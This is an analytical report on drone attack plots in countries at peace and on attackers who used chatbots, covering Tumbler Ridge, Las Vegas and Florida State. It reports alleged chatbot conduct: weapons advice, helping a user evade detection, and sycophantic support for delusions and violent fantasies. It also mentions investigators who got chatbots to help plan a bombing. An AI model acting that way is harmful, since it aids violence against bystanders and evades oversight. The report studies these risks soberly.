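People in countries at peace have planned a fair number of drone attacks and carried out very few. The best-known attempt, against President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela in 2018, injured seven soldiers and killed nobody. American police later broke up a plot against a power facility, and Belgian police broke up one against a prime minister, both before a drone took off. In June 2026 the FBI began arresting members of a group that had allegedly planned to attack a crowd at the White House.

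| Plot | Target | Stage reached | In court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caracas, August 2018 | President Maduro | Two drones exploded | 17 people convicted in 2022 |
| Tennessee, November 2024 | An electricity substation | Arrest beside the drone, with inert explosives | Guilty plea, September 2025 |
| Belgium, October 2025 | Prime Minister Bart De Wever, among others | A home-made device that did not work | Two men charged |
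| Washington, June 2026 | The crowd and officials at a White House event | Guns and marked maps | Eight men indicted |

### Caracas

Maduro was speaking at a military parade on 4 August 2018 when two drones carrying explosives blew up, one in the air and the other against a nearby apartment block. Live television showed soldiers breaking ranks and running. The government said its jamming equipment had thrown the drones off course. Some firefighters at first told reporters that a gas cylinder had exploded in a flat, but video shows a drone exploding in mid-air. In 2019, a man who said he had helped organise the attack described it to CNN.

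It is less clear who was behind the attack. A little-known group calling itself Soldiers in T-shirts claimed responsibility, while Maduro blamed Colombia's president and exiles in Florida. In August 2022 a Venezuelan court sentenced 17 people to between five and 30 years in prison, including Juan Requesens, an opposition lawmaker, who received eight years. UN investigators had reported in 2020 that Venezuelan officers tortured some of the suspects they held, so the verdicts are poor evidence of who took part.

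The Caracas attack is the clearest proof that conspirators in a country without a war can fly explosives close to a heavily guarded event. It is weaker evidence about mass killing, because the attackers seem to have been trying to kill one man. Even so, two drones exploded near hundreds of soldiers standing close together and killed none of them, which is consistent with the low death tolls from small drones in Iraq and Colombia.

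### Tennessee

Skyler Philippi, a white supremacist from Columbia, Tennessee, wanted to black out part of Nashville. He had belonged to the neo-Nazi group Atomwaffen Division and hoped to speed up the collapse of American society. The plan developed over about five months, almost entirely under FBI observation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Middle District of Tennessee, in *Columbia Man Pleads Guilty to Attempting to Use a Weapon*. In June 2024 he told an informant he wanted to commit a mass shooting at a YMCA, a community sports centre. In July he told another informant about attacking electricity substations. By September he had scouted one and ordered explosives from undercover FBI employees.

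On 2 November, after a hotel ritual honouring the Norse god Odin, he drove to the site with them. Agents arrested him with the drone switched on and the bomb beside it. The bomb could not have exploded because the informants had supplied inert devices, the local newspaper Nashville Scene reported. Philippi, then 24, pleaded guilty in September 2025 to two attempt charges, one over the substation and one over the bomb, which American law treats as a weapon of mass destruction. He faced up to life in prison at a sentencing set for 8 January 2026.

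Philippi got further than the Belgian or Washington plotters, but his case is hard to use as evidence of how far a lone attacker can get, because undercover FBI agents supplied the explosives. Without them, he might have had a drone and nothing to put on it. The FBI could reply that he already wanted to kill people before anyone offered him explosives, and that he might have found another source or gone back to his first idea.

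Philippi's first idea, a shooting at a YMCA, was more dangerous to human life. It needed only a gun and a willingness to use it, and the deadliest lone attackers have mostly killed that way. A substation attack might have cut power to thousands of homes and to hospitals, which could have caused deaths indirectly, but it would probably not have killed a crowd. Switching to a drone and a bomb also meant that he had more to obtain and more reason to ask other people for help.

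### Belgium

On 9 October 2025 Belgian prosecutors announced that police in Antwerp had stopped a plot against politicians. Officers had searched several homes and found an improvised device and a 3D printer that they believed the suspects had used to make parts. The device was not operational, and prosecutors said only that the suspects had intended to build a drone (Daily Sabah, *Belgium detains 3 over alleged terrorist plot to attack politicans*). They named no target, but Foreign Minister Maxime Prévot confirmed that Prime Minister De Wever was among those under threat (The National, 2025). *Belgium PM was target of foiled jihadi attack plot* (Camino Gonzalez, 2025) describes the plot as jihadist.

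Police detained three young men and released one for lack of evidence. The other two, aged 18 and 23, faced charges of taking part in a terrorist group, preparing a terrorist offence and attempted terrorist murder, according to The Brussels Times' *Terror suspects who planned attack on Belgian PM will remain in prison*. Other reported targets were the mayor of Antwerp and Geert Wilders, the Dutch far-right leader. That autumn the courts were deciding only whether to keep the two men in custody, and on 15 October a judge ruled that they would stay there.

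Their lawyers then told the Antwerp Court of Appeal that the attack was "technically impossible", in part because the printer could not make a drone or a weapon, The Brussels Times reported. Defence lawyers have every reason to say so, but prosecutors themselves alleged that the men had no drone and that their device did not work. A court can still punish them, since Belgian law makes preparation a crime whether or not the attack would have succeeded. The plot helps forecasters estimate how often people attempt such attacks, but it is almost no help in estimating how often they succeed.

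### The White House plan

The Washington case is the only one of the four in which the alleged aim was to kill a crowd. On 14 June 2026 the Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC), a mixed martial arts company, held a contest on the White House lawn. Prosecutors say a group meant to attack it with explosive drones and snipers. A grand jury in Ohio indicted eight men in July, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Grand Jury Indicts 8 Men in Conspiracies Related to Plot*. The two counts are conspiracy to provide material support to terrorists and conspiracy to murder, Downs (2026) reports in *Ohio Man Among Those Indicted in UFC Plot at White House*. The allegations have not been tested at trial.

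Agents seized guns and marked maps from the group, but the trade site DroneXL (2026) noted that the court papers describe no confirmed explosive drone and a far smaller team than the plan required. One defendant allegedly boasted that he could fly up to 40 drones at once. Another allegedly told the others that he was printing drone parts, then told investigators after his arrest that he had never tried to design a drone and did not know how. He had good reason to play down his role, but his account is consistent with what agents found.

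Authorities learned of the plan because the mother of one defendant, a 19-year-old in Ohio, called the police about his online conversations and the guns he was collecting. His phone led investigators to the rest, according to ABC News' *7 people now face charges in plot targeting UFC event* (2026). The men lived in six states and had to organise by message, so one member's phone could expose the others. On 13 June, the day before the event, the group appeared to drop the plan and talk instead about an attack that prosecutors think was aimed at the football World Cup in Kansas City. Security in Washington may have put them off, or they may have had too few people.

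### Plots in which the drone was not the weapon

Counts of "drone plots" include many in which nobody meant to attack with a drone. *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism* (Dass, 2026) describes eight recent cases, and only the Belgian and Tennessee plots clearly involved flying a weapon at a target in the plotters' own country. A British doctoral student built a prototype drone that he meant to send to Islamic State fighters abroad. A member of the Michigan National Guard allegedly used a drone to scout an army base that he planned to attack with guns. In India, a drone carried weapons across the border to a cell.

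Dass concludes that most of these plots never materialised but that the intention to use drones is growing. That growth is hard to judge from eight cases, since police and journalists have also become more likely to mention any drone they find. He adds that the fear after a drone attack could far exceed the physical harm.

His survey also contains the best argument against complacency, which is that Islamic State's supporters have been publishing instructions for attackers since 2024 and drones are easy to buy. If attackers lack only knowledge, that obstacle could shrink quickly. But past plots suggest that they face several obstacles, since Philippi lacked explosives and the Washington group apparently had little besides guns.

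### Years without an attack

As of early December 2026, no lone actor or small cell was known to have killed ten or more people with a drone outside an armed conflict. This count of zero is more reliable than counts of foiled plots, because an attack on that scale in a country at peace would be widely reported.

A count of zero does not mean that the rate is zero. Suppose such attacks happen at random at an average rate of λ a year. The chance of seeing none in N years is e^(−λN). The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a quiet record is the one at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

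**e^(−λN) = 0.05, so λ = 3.0 / N**

Under the rule of three, an event that has not happened in N years has an upper bound of about 3/N on its yearly rate. Islamic State first killed with a small drone in October 2016, about ten years ago. With N = 10, the upper bound for mass-casualty drone attacks outside war zones is 0.3 a year, or one every three years and four months. If the true rate were higher, the chance of ten years without such an attack would be less than 5 per cent.

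| Counting from | N | Upper bound per year | At most one every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, when cheap camera drones became common | 14 | 0.21 | 4.7 years |
| October 2016, Islamic State's first drone killing | 10 | 0.30 | 3.3 years |
| August 2018, the Caracas attack | 8 | 0.38 | 2.7 years |

The bound is loose. If the true rate were one attack in fifty years, the chance of ten years without an attack would be 82 per cent, and if it were one in ten years, the chance would still be 37 per cent. We can't distinguish between these rates from the record. The bound is also the same for attacks that kill ten people as for attacks that kill a thousand, although the deadlier attacks must be much rarer.

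Tin and colleagues' fifty-year count of terrorist attacks that killed more than ten people averages about 127 a year. Drone attacks by lone actors or small cells in peaceful countries could have added at most about one to every 400 of those. The comparison is inexact because many of the counted attacks happened in wars, but attackers using trucks and rifles still killed that many people in countries at peace in 2025, as in New Orleans and at Bondi Beach.

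The bound describes the average rate over the past ten years. It does not forecast the next ten, because it assumes a constant rate. There is good reason to think the rate might rise, since drones have become cheaper and easier to fly, and many more people have watched them kill in Ukraine. If the rate had doubled every two years since 2016, the same ten years without an attack would be compatible, at the same 5 per cent level, with a rate today of about 1.1 attacks a year, more than three times the simple bound. Nobody knows whether the rate has been rising like that, and a record with no attacks is not enough to tell.

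### The warnings so far

Officials have been predicting a drone attack in the United States for about as long as the period this record covers. In September 2017 Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, told senators he expected terrorists to use drones there imminently. The Police Executive Research Forum (PERF), a Washington think tank run for police chiefs, published what it called a "wake-up call" about malicious drones after a meeting in 2019. At that meeting John Miller, a deputy commissioner of the New York police, said drones kept him up at night. Jessica Tisch, New York's police commissioner, used almost the same words in 2026.

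PERF's warnings became more urgent in 2026. In March, in *American police must prepare for drones and other threats* (2026), PERF's executive director, Chuck Wexler, urged police to prepare for drone strikes or smaller attacks linked to the American and Israeli war with Iran. His first example of an attack apparently inspired by the war was a man who drove a truck into a synagogue in Michigan. In May, in *American police leaders discuss the threat of malicious drones* (2026), he called the threat unprecedented and wrote that an attack in the United States was "only a matter of time".

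The full report, *A Clear and Present Danger*, followed in September. SmarterArticles' *AI Drones and Police Warnings* (2026), a blog essay about it, finds the report more careful than its title. PERF based it on a meeting of about 150 police executives, officials and industry representatives and on answers from 269 police agencies. In his foreword, Wexler compared the danger to the "failure of imagination" before September 2001 and warned that the lack of an attack does not mean there is no threat. PERF acknowledges that the United States has not had even the small drone attacks that have injured people elsewhere. Although news coverage stressed artificial intelligence, the report has little about it beyond Wexler's remark that some drones in Ukraine now steer themselves and are harder to stop. Motorola Solutions, which sells equipment to police forces, supports the series in which the report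 appeared, so its recommendations should be read with some care, though this is no reason to dismiss its figures.

Wray's was the most testable of these warnings, because "imminently" should mean less than nine years, and it was wrong as a prediction of an attack that would cause casualties. "Only a matter of time" can't be wrong, because it would be true even if the rate were one attack in fifty years.

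The officials were right that people would try. Philippi's plot was real, and the alleged White House plotters talked about the World Cup a month after Wexler named it as a possible target. The warnings have predicted attempts much better than deaths. They may also have helped to prevent some attacks by prompting police to prepare, which would make accurate warnings look like false alarms. Nobody can measure that effect, but it can hardly explain the lack of such attacks at the thousands of events that had no defence against drones.

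Similar warnings continue. In March 2026 the Lowy Institute's *The ungoverned sky* described domestic extremists' access to drones as a growing challenge. *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (Ruberry, 2026) quotes analysts who thought that the global jihadist movement could no longer mount an operation as sophisticated as the September 2001 attacks, but that new technology had made the danger just as great. Their judgement of the movement's capability rests on twenty-five years of evidence, while their claim about new technology is a forecast.

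### Careless flights and hostile ones

The largest numbers in the warnings are counts of illegal flights. PERF's figures include 2,800 incursions into the airspace around American football stadiums in one season and about 23,000 illegal flights a month in New York City. Few of these pilots meant harm. Michael Torphy, who helps run the FBI's work on drones, told the police chiefs that about 99.5 per cent of the people his colleagues encounter are "careless and clueless".

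New York's figure mostly reflects its law. The city bans nearly all take-offs and landings without a permit, so the total would include a tourist filming from a park as well as a man planning an attack. The 23,000 a month also seems to refer to June and July, according to Wexler's account in May of the city's presentation to PERF, so multiplying it by twelve would probably overstate the annual total.

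If Torphy's share held for New York, about 230 of the 46,000 flights in those two months would have had a pilot who was neither careless nor clueless. None of those flights was an attack. The remaining half a per cent must therefore be mostly people who knowingly break the rules for other reasons, such as smuggling or getting a better picture. A small part may be hostile reconnaissance, which *Small Drones, Big Problems* (Stein and Ball, 2025) distinguishes from hobbyists straying.

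The 2026 World Cup was a better test, because officers examined many of the drones. The Federal Aviation Administration closed the airspace within three nautical miles of each American stadium on match days. The FBI detected more than 1,600 drones trying to enter the restricted zones around venues and seized more than 700, according to *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup* (Putman, 2026). White House counterterrorism director Sebastian Gorka told reporters that none of the seized drones was armed and that hobbyists and others who did not know the rules had been flying them, according to *White House official says no weaponized drones seized during FIFA World Cup* (Shepardson, 2026). According to PERF's report, nobody had been charged over their use, though SmarterArticles mentions one operator near Dallas who has since reportedly faced federal charges.

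None of the 700 seized drones carried a weapon. By the rule of three, the share of armed drones in the population they came from could still be as high as 3/700, or about one in 230. But the seized drones are not a fair sample, because officers find careless pilots more easily than careful ones and seized fewer than half of the drones they detected. Still, no attack took place, and an attacker who had brought an armed drone to a match would have had little reason to take it home unused.

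Careless flights still make hostile ones harder to spot, which is the best argument for treating 23,000 of them as a security problem. They also reveal weak defences. Sean Patterson, police chief at the University of Tennessee, told PERF that a drone hovered over a sold-out stadium concert in 2026 without the venue's software detecting it. His main worry was getting 80,000 people out of an old building. By causing panic, a small drone could do more harm than its payload alone would. The closest thing to a test of this is the Caracas attack, where soldiers ran, but on an open avenue rather than inside a crowded building.

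### What the law does

Four kinds of law apply to drone attacks. Flight rules close the airspace over stadiums and cities. Registration links a drone to its owner. Counter-drone laws determine who may disable a drone in flight, and criminal law lets prosecutors charge people who are still preparing an attack.

Flight rules and registration have little direct effect on a would-be murderer, because closed airspace will not deter someone willing to spend his life in prison for a bombing. More than a million drones are registered in the United States, according to Stein and Ball, and most registered drones must broadcast an electronic licence plate. Torphy told the chiefs that this system catches only the careless, but he thought it valuable because officers who can quickly rule out hobbyists have more time for anyone who remains. New York's ban does little to help officers rule out hobbyists,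 because so many people ignore it.

Until recently American police could do little about a drone they judged to be hostile. Only the departments of Defense, Justice, Energy and Homeland Security had full authority to detect and counter one, according to Police1's *The next drone threat won’t look like the last*. The Safer Skies Act, which Congress passed in December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, extended the power to state and local police who complete a two-week FBI course in Alabama. The FBI was teaching its fourth class in May 2026, with at most 16 students in each, so no more than 64 officers could have taken the course a month before the World Cup, in a country with about 18,000 police agencies. Europol, the EU's police agency, thinks that European officers' ability to counter criminals' drones at scale is also still limited, and that regulation, training and equipment all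 lag, according to eucrim's *Europol Report on the Impact of Robotics and Unmanned Systems*.

These powers could prevent deaths if an attacker launched a drone near a protected event, but they have played no known part in stopping the plots so far. Informants exposed Philippi, and a mother exposed the alleged Washington plotters. The decisive law in both cases was the one that let prosecutors act before an attack. American prosecutors did not need a working bomb to charge Philippi with an attempt, or a drone to charge eight men with conspiracy.

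There is little evidence that any of this deters people, partly because people who give up in private leave no trace. Philippi knew that the authorities might be watching for drone attackers, and he changed his preparations instead of dropping his plan. The Washington group appeared to abandon one target and turn to another. Both cases look more like adaptation than deterrence, but because these cases came to light, they could not have shown anyone being deterred.

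The law's clearer effect is to add to what an attacker has to do without being noticed. Someone who wants an armed drone usually has to obtain explosives, learn to fly and test what he has built, and he may look for help with each step, whereas someone with a rifle may have nothing left to arrange. An informant or a relative could notice any of these steps, and laws against preparing an attack make them grounds for arrest. This would explain why drone plots have failed in peaceful countries even where almost nobody could shoot a drone down.

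Arresting suspects early makes them harder to prosecute, because police have less evidence that an attack would have happened and the case depends more on what the suspects said. Belgian police had to release one of their three suspects for lack of evidence, and lawyers for the other two based their defense on how little the men had built. Prosecutors in Ohio will have to persuade a jury that eight men who had guns, maps and extensive chats, but no confirmed explosive drone, had actually agreed to commit murder.

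## Attackers who used chatbots: Las Vegas, Palm Springs and later cases

Skyler Philippi needed help with his plan to bomb a substation, and the people he turned to were working for the FBI. A chatbot could have answered some of his questions without reporting him. Kempkey and colleagues think AI could help would-be attackers because it adapts to the user as a human adviser would, while letting him keep working alone. Since January 2025, police and prosecutors have linked chatbot conversations to a growing number of attacks.

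By July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that counters terrorists' use of the internet, had recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI gave practical help with terrorism or mass violence. Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention body, reports that these cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. That is a little over two deaths per case, though "linked" is a loose standard. MEMRI, a Washington institute that monitors extremist media, has a similar list, described in The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025). It includes the New Orleans truck attack because the attacker used smart glasses with AI features, but that does not show that he asked an AI for anything.

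Four cases are publicly documented well enough to examine closely. Much of what is known about two of them, the shootings at Florida State University and in Tumbler Ridge, comes from lawsuits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

| Attack | Victims, without the attacker | Help sought | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | None killed, 7 injured | Facts about explosives, ammunition and purchases | Public information with warnings, says OpenAI |
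| Florida State University, 2025 | 2 killed, 6 injured | Firearms, crowds and publicity | Answers, Florida alleges |
| Palm Springs, May 2025 | None killed, 4 injured | Research on explosives | Unclear |
| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | 8 killed, 27 wounded | Weapons, planning and approval | Answers, plaintiffs allege; OpenAI closed one account |

### Las Vegas and Palm Springs

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Green Beret, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before it exploded. Fortune (2025) reported that seven people nearby suffered minor injuries. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition, where to buy what he needed and how to stay anonymous. The sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called this a "game changer", according to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*.

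OpenAI told Scripps News that ChatGPT had given Livelsberger information already on the internet, along with warnings against illegal activity. So ChatGPT answered at least some of his questions, but he could probably have found the same facts with a search engine. He had also served twice in Afghanistan and needed less advice about weapons than most people.

The chatbot may have saved him some time, but it is hard to see how it affected the death toll. Officials concluded from his writings that he did not intend to kill anyone else, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Green Beret who exploded Cybertruck outside Trump hotel in Las Vegas*. He left notes describing the explosion as a stunt to wake the country up to its problems, Fortune reported. McMahill's phrase fairly describes how police work has changed, since detectives now have a new kind of record to search, but it overstates what the chatbot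 did for the attacker.

Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025, a day when it was closed. He died, and the blast injured four other people, according to The Korea Daily's *Korean American Charged in Palm Springs Bombing, Supplied 270 Pounds of Explosives*. It also damaged buildings over several blocks. The FBI called the bombing terrorism, and the Justice Department said Bartkus acted on a fringe belief that people should not have children.

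The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, lists the bombing as a case of alleged chatbot research on explosives and includes the New York Times report *Man Charged With Providing Material Used in Fertility Clinic Bombing* (2025). According to a federal complaint described by the Los Angeles Times (2025), Bartkus did some of his research three days before Daniel Park came to stay with him for two weeks. Prosecutors alleged that Park sent him chemicals before the visit and paid for more in the days before the attack. The two had met in online forums and experimented with explosives in Bartkus's garage, according to *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025).

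Livelsberger loaded his truck with fireworks and fuel, while Bartkus experimented with chemicals, which probably takes more skill, so good advice might have mattered more in Palm Springs than in Las Vegas. But Bartkus also had a partner, a supply of materials and months to practise, all sources of the tacit knowledge that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks documents cannot provide. Park died in federal custody, KIRO 7 reported, so no jury will hear how much the chatbot contributed compared with him.

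In a less well documented case from MEMRI's list, an Israeli teenager consulted ChatGPT in March 2025 before trying to stab a border policeman at a police station. A knife attack requires almost no information, so whatever he asked is unlikely to have improved his chances.

### Two shootings

Two people died and six were injured in a shooting at Florida State University. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which made Florida the first US state to sue OpenAI, alleges that the accused student, Phoenix Ikner, asked ChatGPT about his gun, when part of the campus was busy and how much publicity a shooting would get, and that ChatGPT answered. According to the Miami Herald, the state opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's role in April 2026, after prosecutors had reviewed the chat logs.

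A search engine could have supplied nearly all of this information. Gun makers publish manuals, and a student can see when his campus is crowded. The chatbot did put the answers in one place and, according to Florida, kept answering as the pattern of questions became more alarming. This is a serious complaint about OpenAI's safeguards, but it is weaker evidence that the chatbot made the shooting possible or raised the death toll.

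Of these cases, the attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most strongly suggests that chatbots have made a difference. In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old brother in the small town, then attacked a secondary school. She killed eight people in all and wounded 27 before killing herself, according to ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026). Florida's figure of nine dead probably includes her. With 35 people killed or wounded, the attack passes Quillen's threshold for a mass-casualty attack but not Janes'. Without evidence of a political, religious or social aim, it would not count as terrorism.

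Eight months before the attack, OpenAI closed her account because she had discussed gun violence, and she opened another. Survivors, victims' relatives and the British Columbia government are suing the company. In an amended complaint in December 2026, they allege that ChatGPT then helped her avoid further detection, and that for more than a year it gave her advice about weapons and went along with her fantasies of mass killing.

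Much of the weapons advice could have come from a search engine or a gun forum. However, the plaintiffs also allege that ChatGPT helped her solve a practical problem with her own equipment. A chatbot would have its greatest advantage over a search engine here, because it can work through the details of the user's own problem. The claim has not yet been tested at trial, but if it is true and the help worked, Tumbler Ridge is the clearest known case in which a chatbot may have made an attack deadlier.

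OpenAI's failure to tell the police may have mattered more than any answer its model gave. The plaintiffs allege that the company's own threat specialists urged it to report her first account to the Canadian police and that its leaders refused because they feared liability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in April for not alerting the police, so the dispute is about why the company didn't report the account. OpenAI says it has since improved how it assesses and passes on threats of violence and how it detects banned users who return.

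Van Rootselaar had allegedly confided in a person too. US prosecutors have charged a woman in Washington state with conspiracy, alleging that she chatted with the teenager for months, gave advice and agreed not to call the police. Both a company and an acquaintance had apparently learned of Van Rootselaar's intentions, and neither passed the warning on.

Plotters could confide in chatbots instead of friends and family, who would then have less to report. The chatbot company would have a written record, which is better evidence than a relative's memory, but it can help stop an attack only if somebody reads it in time and acts.

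### Chatbots as encouragement

A chatbot may also affect violence by expressing approval of it. In this respect it is more like an online forum or a sympathetic friend than a search engine, which does not converse with the user.

The best-known early case is that of Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested at Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021. He had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II with a chatbot that he treated as his girlfriend. The idea was his own, but the chatbot's replies may have strengthened his resolve. He hurt nobody, and a British court later convicted him of treason.

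Florida's complaint includes killings by people who had apparently lost touch with reality. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother and then himself in 2025, after ChatGPT allegedly supported his belief that she was poisoning him. Samuel Whittemore killed his wife in Maine after spending several hours a day with the chatbot and coming to believe that robots were taking over the world. Neither killing was an attempt at terrorism.

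Florida blames sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with and flatter users. Its evidence includes a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT answered "yes" about ten times as often as "no". This is weak evidence, since many of those questions may have deserved a yes. Florida has better evidence in the case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian whom ChatGPT persuaded over several weeks that he had made a great mathematical discovery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the logs and found that the model had agreed with Brooks in 86 per cent of its messages and flattered him in 91 per cent. Brooks harmed no one, but his case shows that a chatbot can sustain a false belief for weeks in a person who repeatedly asks whether it is true.

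If encouragement from chatbots matters, it should mainly raise the attempt rate, where even a small effect could be important. If chatbots persuaded one more in every 10,000 of Jenkins's 60,000 sympathisers to attack, the number of attackers would rise from 25 to 31, an increase of nearly a quarter. But chatbots could also dissuade people. In its reply to Florida, OpenAI said that its models had repeatedly urged users to seek support in the real world, according to Radio Royal. Nobody has good figures for either effect.

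Other people also encouraged some of these attackers. Bartkus found Park in a forum, and Van Rootselaar allegedly had a contact in Washington state. A chatbot is easier to find than a person like that, is available at any hour and keeps responding. However, a human accomplice can send chemicals, and Islamic State's online propaganda inspired attackers years before ChatGPT existed.

### The states' suits

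The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in separate state courts on 14 October 2026. All except Arizona's are Republicans. They allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps users plan violence, including mass shootings, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

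OpenAI replied that its product has "industry-leading" protections for different ages, which many rivals lack, that "no system can be perfect", and that it wanted to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), all the incidents in the suits may predate the version of ChatGPT for teenagers that the company introduced in August. The states doubt that the newer version is safer. Common Sense Media, which reviews media for children, has found that some of that version's protections do not work as intended.

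These cases may do little to settle how much chatbots contribute to attacks. The states are suing under consumer-protection law and mainly argue that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its product. A state could win that argument without proving that the chatbot caused any particular shooting. The suits by victims' families raise the question of causation more directly, and court orders in those cases have already made more of the Tumbler Ridge logs public.

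### Boko Haram's training units

Armed groups use chatbots too. Antonia Juelich, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two rival factions in north-eastern Nigeria. Both factions were using AI for help with weapons, planning, security and reviews of past operations, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* reports that Juelich told AFP the factions had dedicated units and organised training in using chatbots.

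Her findings conflict with the usual view among researchers. An analysis published by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes terrorists' adoption of generative AI as slow and piecemeal, with fairly limited effects. Both could be right about different groups, because an organisation with territory and thousands of fighters can train a few specialists, while a lone attacker has to teach himself.

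Juelich's interviews are better evidence of how the factions used chatbots than of whether the chatbots made a difference. Former members can describe what they asked a chatbot, but they can't easily know whether an attack would have failed without it. Boko Haram and its Islamic State rival were killing large numbers of people long before chatbots existed. A chatbot may help these fighters more than it would help a Western attacker, especially where they have few manuals in a language they read, but that is a guess.

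### What the logs leave out

Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, reported a notable rise in cases in their database that year. Plotters used AI to learn, picture their attacks and refine their plans. But chatbot use had also grown greatly among the general public by then. OpenAI says hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every day, so police would find it on more attackers' phones even if it had no effect on the attackers.

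The useful comparison is between attackers and similar people who did not attack. Let s be the share of attackers who used a chatbot and u the share of comparable people who did. The risk of attack among users, relative to non-users, is then:

**relative risk = (s / u) ÷ ((1 − s) / (1 − u))**

Nobody has measured what share of attackers or of comparable people used chatbots, so the following numbers are invented. If half of attackers and 40 per cent of comparable people used them, users would attack at 1.25 times the average rate and non-users at 0.83 times, making users 1.5 times as likely to attack. If half of comparable people also used them, users and non-users would be equally likely to attack. Even a high ratio would not prove that chatbots caused attacks, since people planning violence may seek them out.

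Investigators also find chat logs mainly because an attack or an arrest has already happened. When a model refuses to help and the user gives up, there is no crime to investigate and no reason to publish the conversation. The same is true when a chatbot talks someone out of violence. A collection of attackers' logs would therefore look alarming even if chatbots prevented more attacks than they assisted. Refusals are not reliable, however. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got four leading chatbots to help plan a bombing.

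Known cases may also leave out some chatbot use. Police may never recover a dead attacker's chats, and a plotter who runs a model on his own computer leaves no record with any company. Florida accuses ChatGPT both of being shockingly unreliable and of helping killers. An attacker who trusted a wrong answer might fail without anyone tracing the failure to the chatbot.

AI companies hold the records that could fill these gaps. *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) found that none of the main risk frameworks at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind treats terrorism as a separate risk, although all three companies ban terrorist use. Heath proposes a shared system in which companies and governments would collect, check and circulate cases of misuse. He runs an AI safety company and tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, so he stands to gain from more of this work, but his proposal would produce better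 evidence than lawsuits do. The system would be most useful if companies also reported refusals and, where known, what the refused users did next.

### A gradual change

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Daniel Byman and V.S. Subrahmanian argue that AI will lower barriers to terrorism gradually rather than transform it overnight. They expect it to make propaganda, recruitment, disinformation and planning faster and cheaper. Terrorists have usually preferred reliable, affordable methods such as guns, bombs and vehicles, according to HSToday's *Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Terrorism by Expanding Existing Threats*. Byman and Subrahmanian warn that a focus on sophisticated AI-enabled attacks could distract from the ordinary ways AI helps groups survive and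 grow.

Heath takes the opposing view that AI is already a force multiplier for terrorists. The known attacks by individuals fit the CSIS brief better. The attackers used guns, a knife and explosives, and in most cases the chatbot gave them facts they could have found elsewhere. The number of attacks in the West also barely changed in 2025, when Broekaert and Webber saw AI use surge, and the rise in deaths came mostly from the attacks in New Orleans and at Bondi Beach. The best evidence against the word "gradual" is Juelich's study, which found that two armed factions had made AI part of their routine much faster than researchers had thought.

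The brief also predicts that AI will help governments to analyse information and detect threats. So far, chat logs have mostly helped after attacks. Within a week of the Las Vegas attack, police told reporters what Livelsberger had asked the chatbot. Logs could be just as useful in prosecuting people whom police arrest before they attack, when there is often little proof of what they intended.

Using chat logs to prevent attacks is harder, and Byman and Subrahmanian acknowledge the danger to privacy and civil liberties. If one ChatGPT user in a million wrote something alarming enough to report each day, police would receive hundreds of new reports every day, nearly all about people who would never hurt anyone. Van Rootselaar's case should have been easier, because OpenAI had already judged her conversations serious enough to close her account.

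## Tests of how much AI helps a would-be attacker

Chat logs show what attackers asked a chatbot, but not how their attacks would have gone without it. To estimate how much AI helps, researchers can recruit people who lack the relevant skills and give some of them an AI tool and the rest only the internet. Everyone attempts the same harmless task, chosen because it resembles a dangerous one. The difference between the groups' results is an estimate of "uplift", the added help from AI.

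The strongest published trials concern biology, because a biological weapon could in principle kill far more people than a bomb. They are less direct evidence of how much AI would help someone attack with a drone.

### How a trial measures uplift

Researchers often report uplift as a ratio:

**uplift = success rate with AI ÷ success rate without AI**

A ratio of 1 means AI made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means the success rate was twice as high with it. Researchers assign people to the groups at random because volunteers who choose to use AI may be more capable or motivated to begin with. The comparison group has internet access because a real attacker would too.

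Testing people on a harmless task keeps the research safe but limits what it can show about real attacks, because participants don't have to hide from the police, buy anything suspicious or want to kill.

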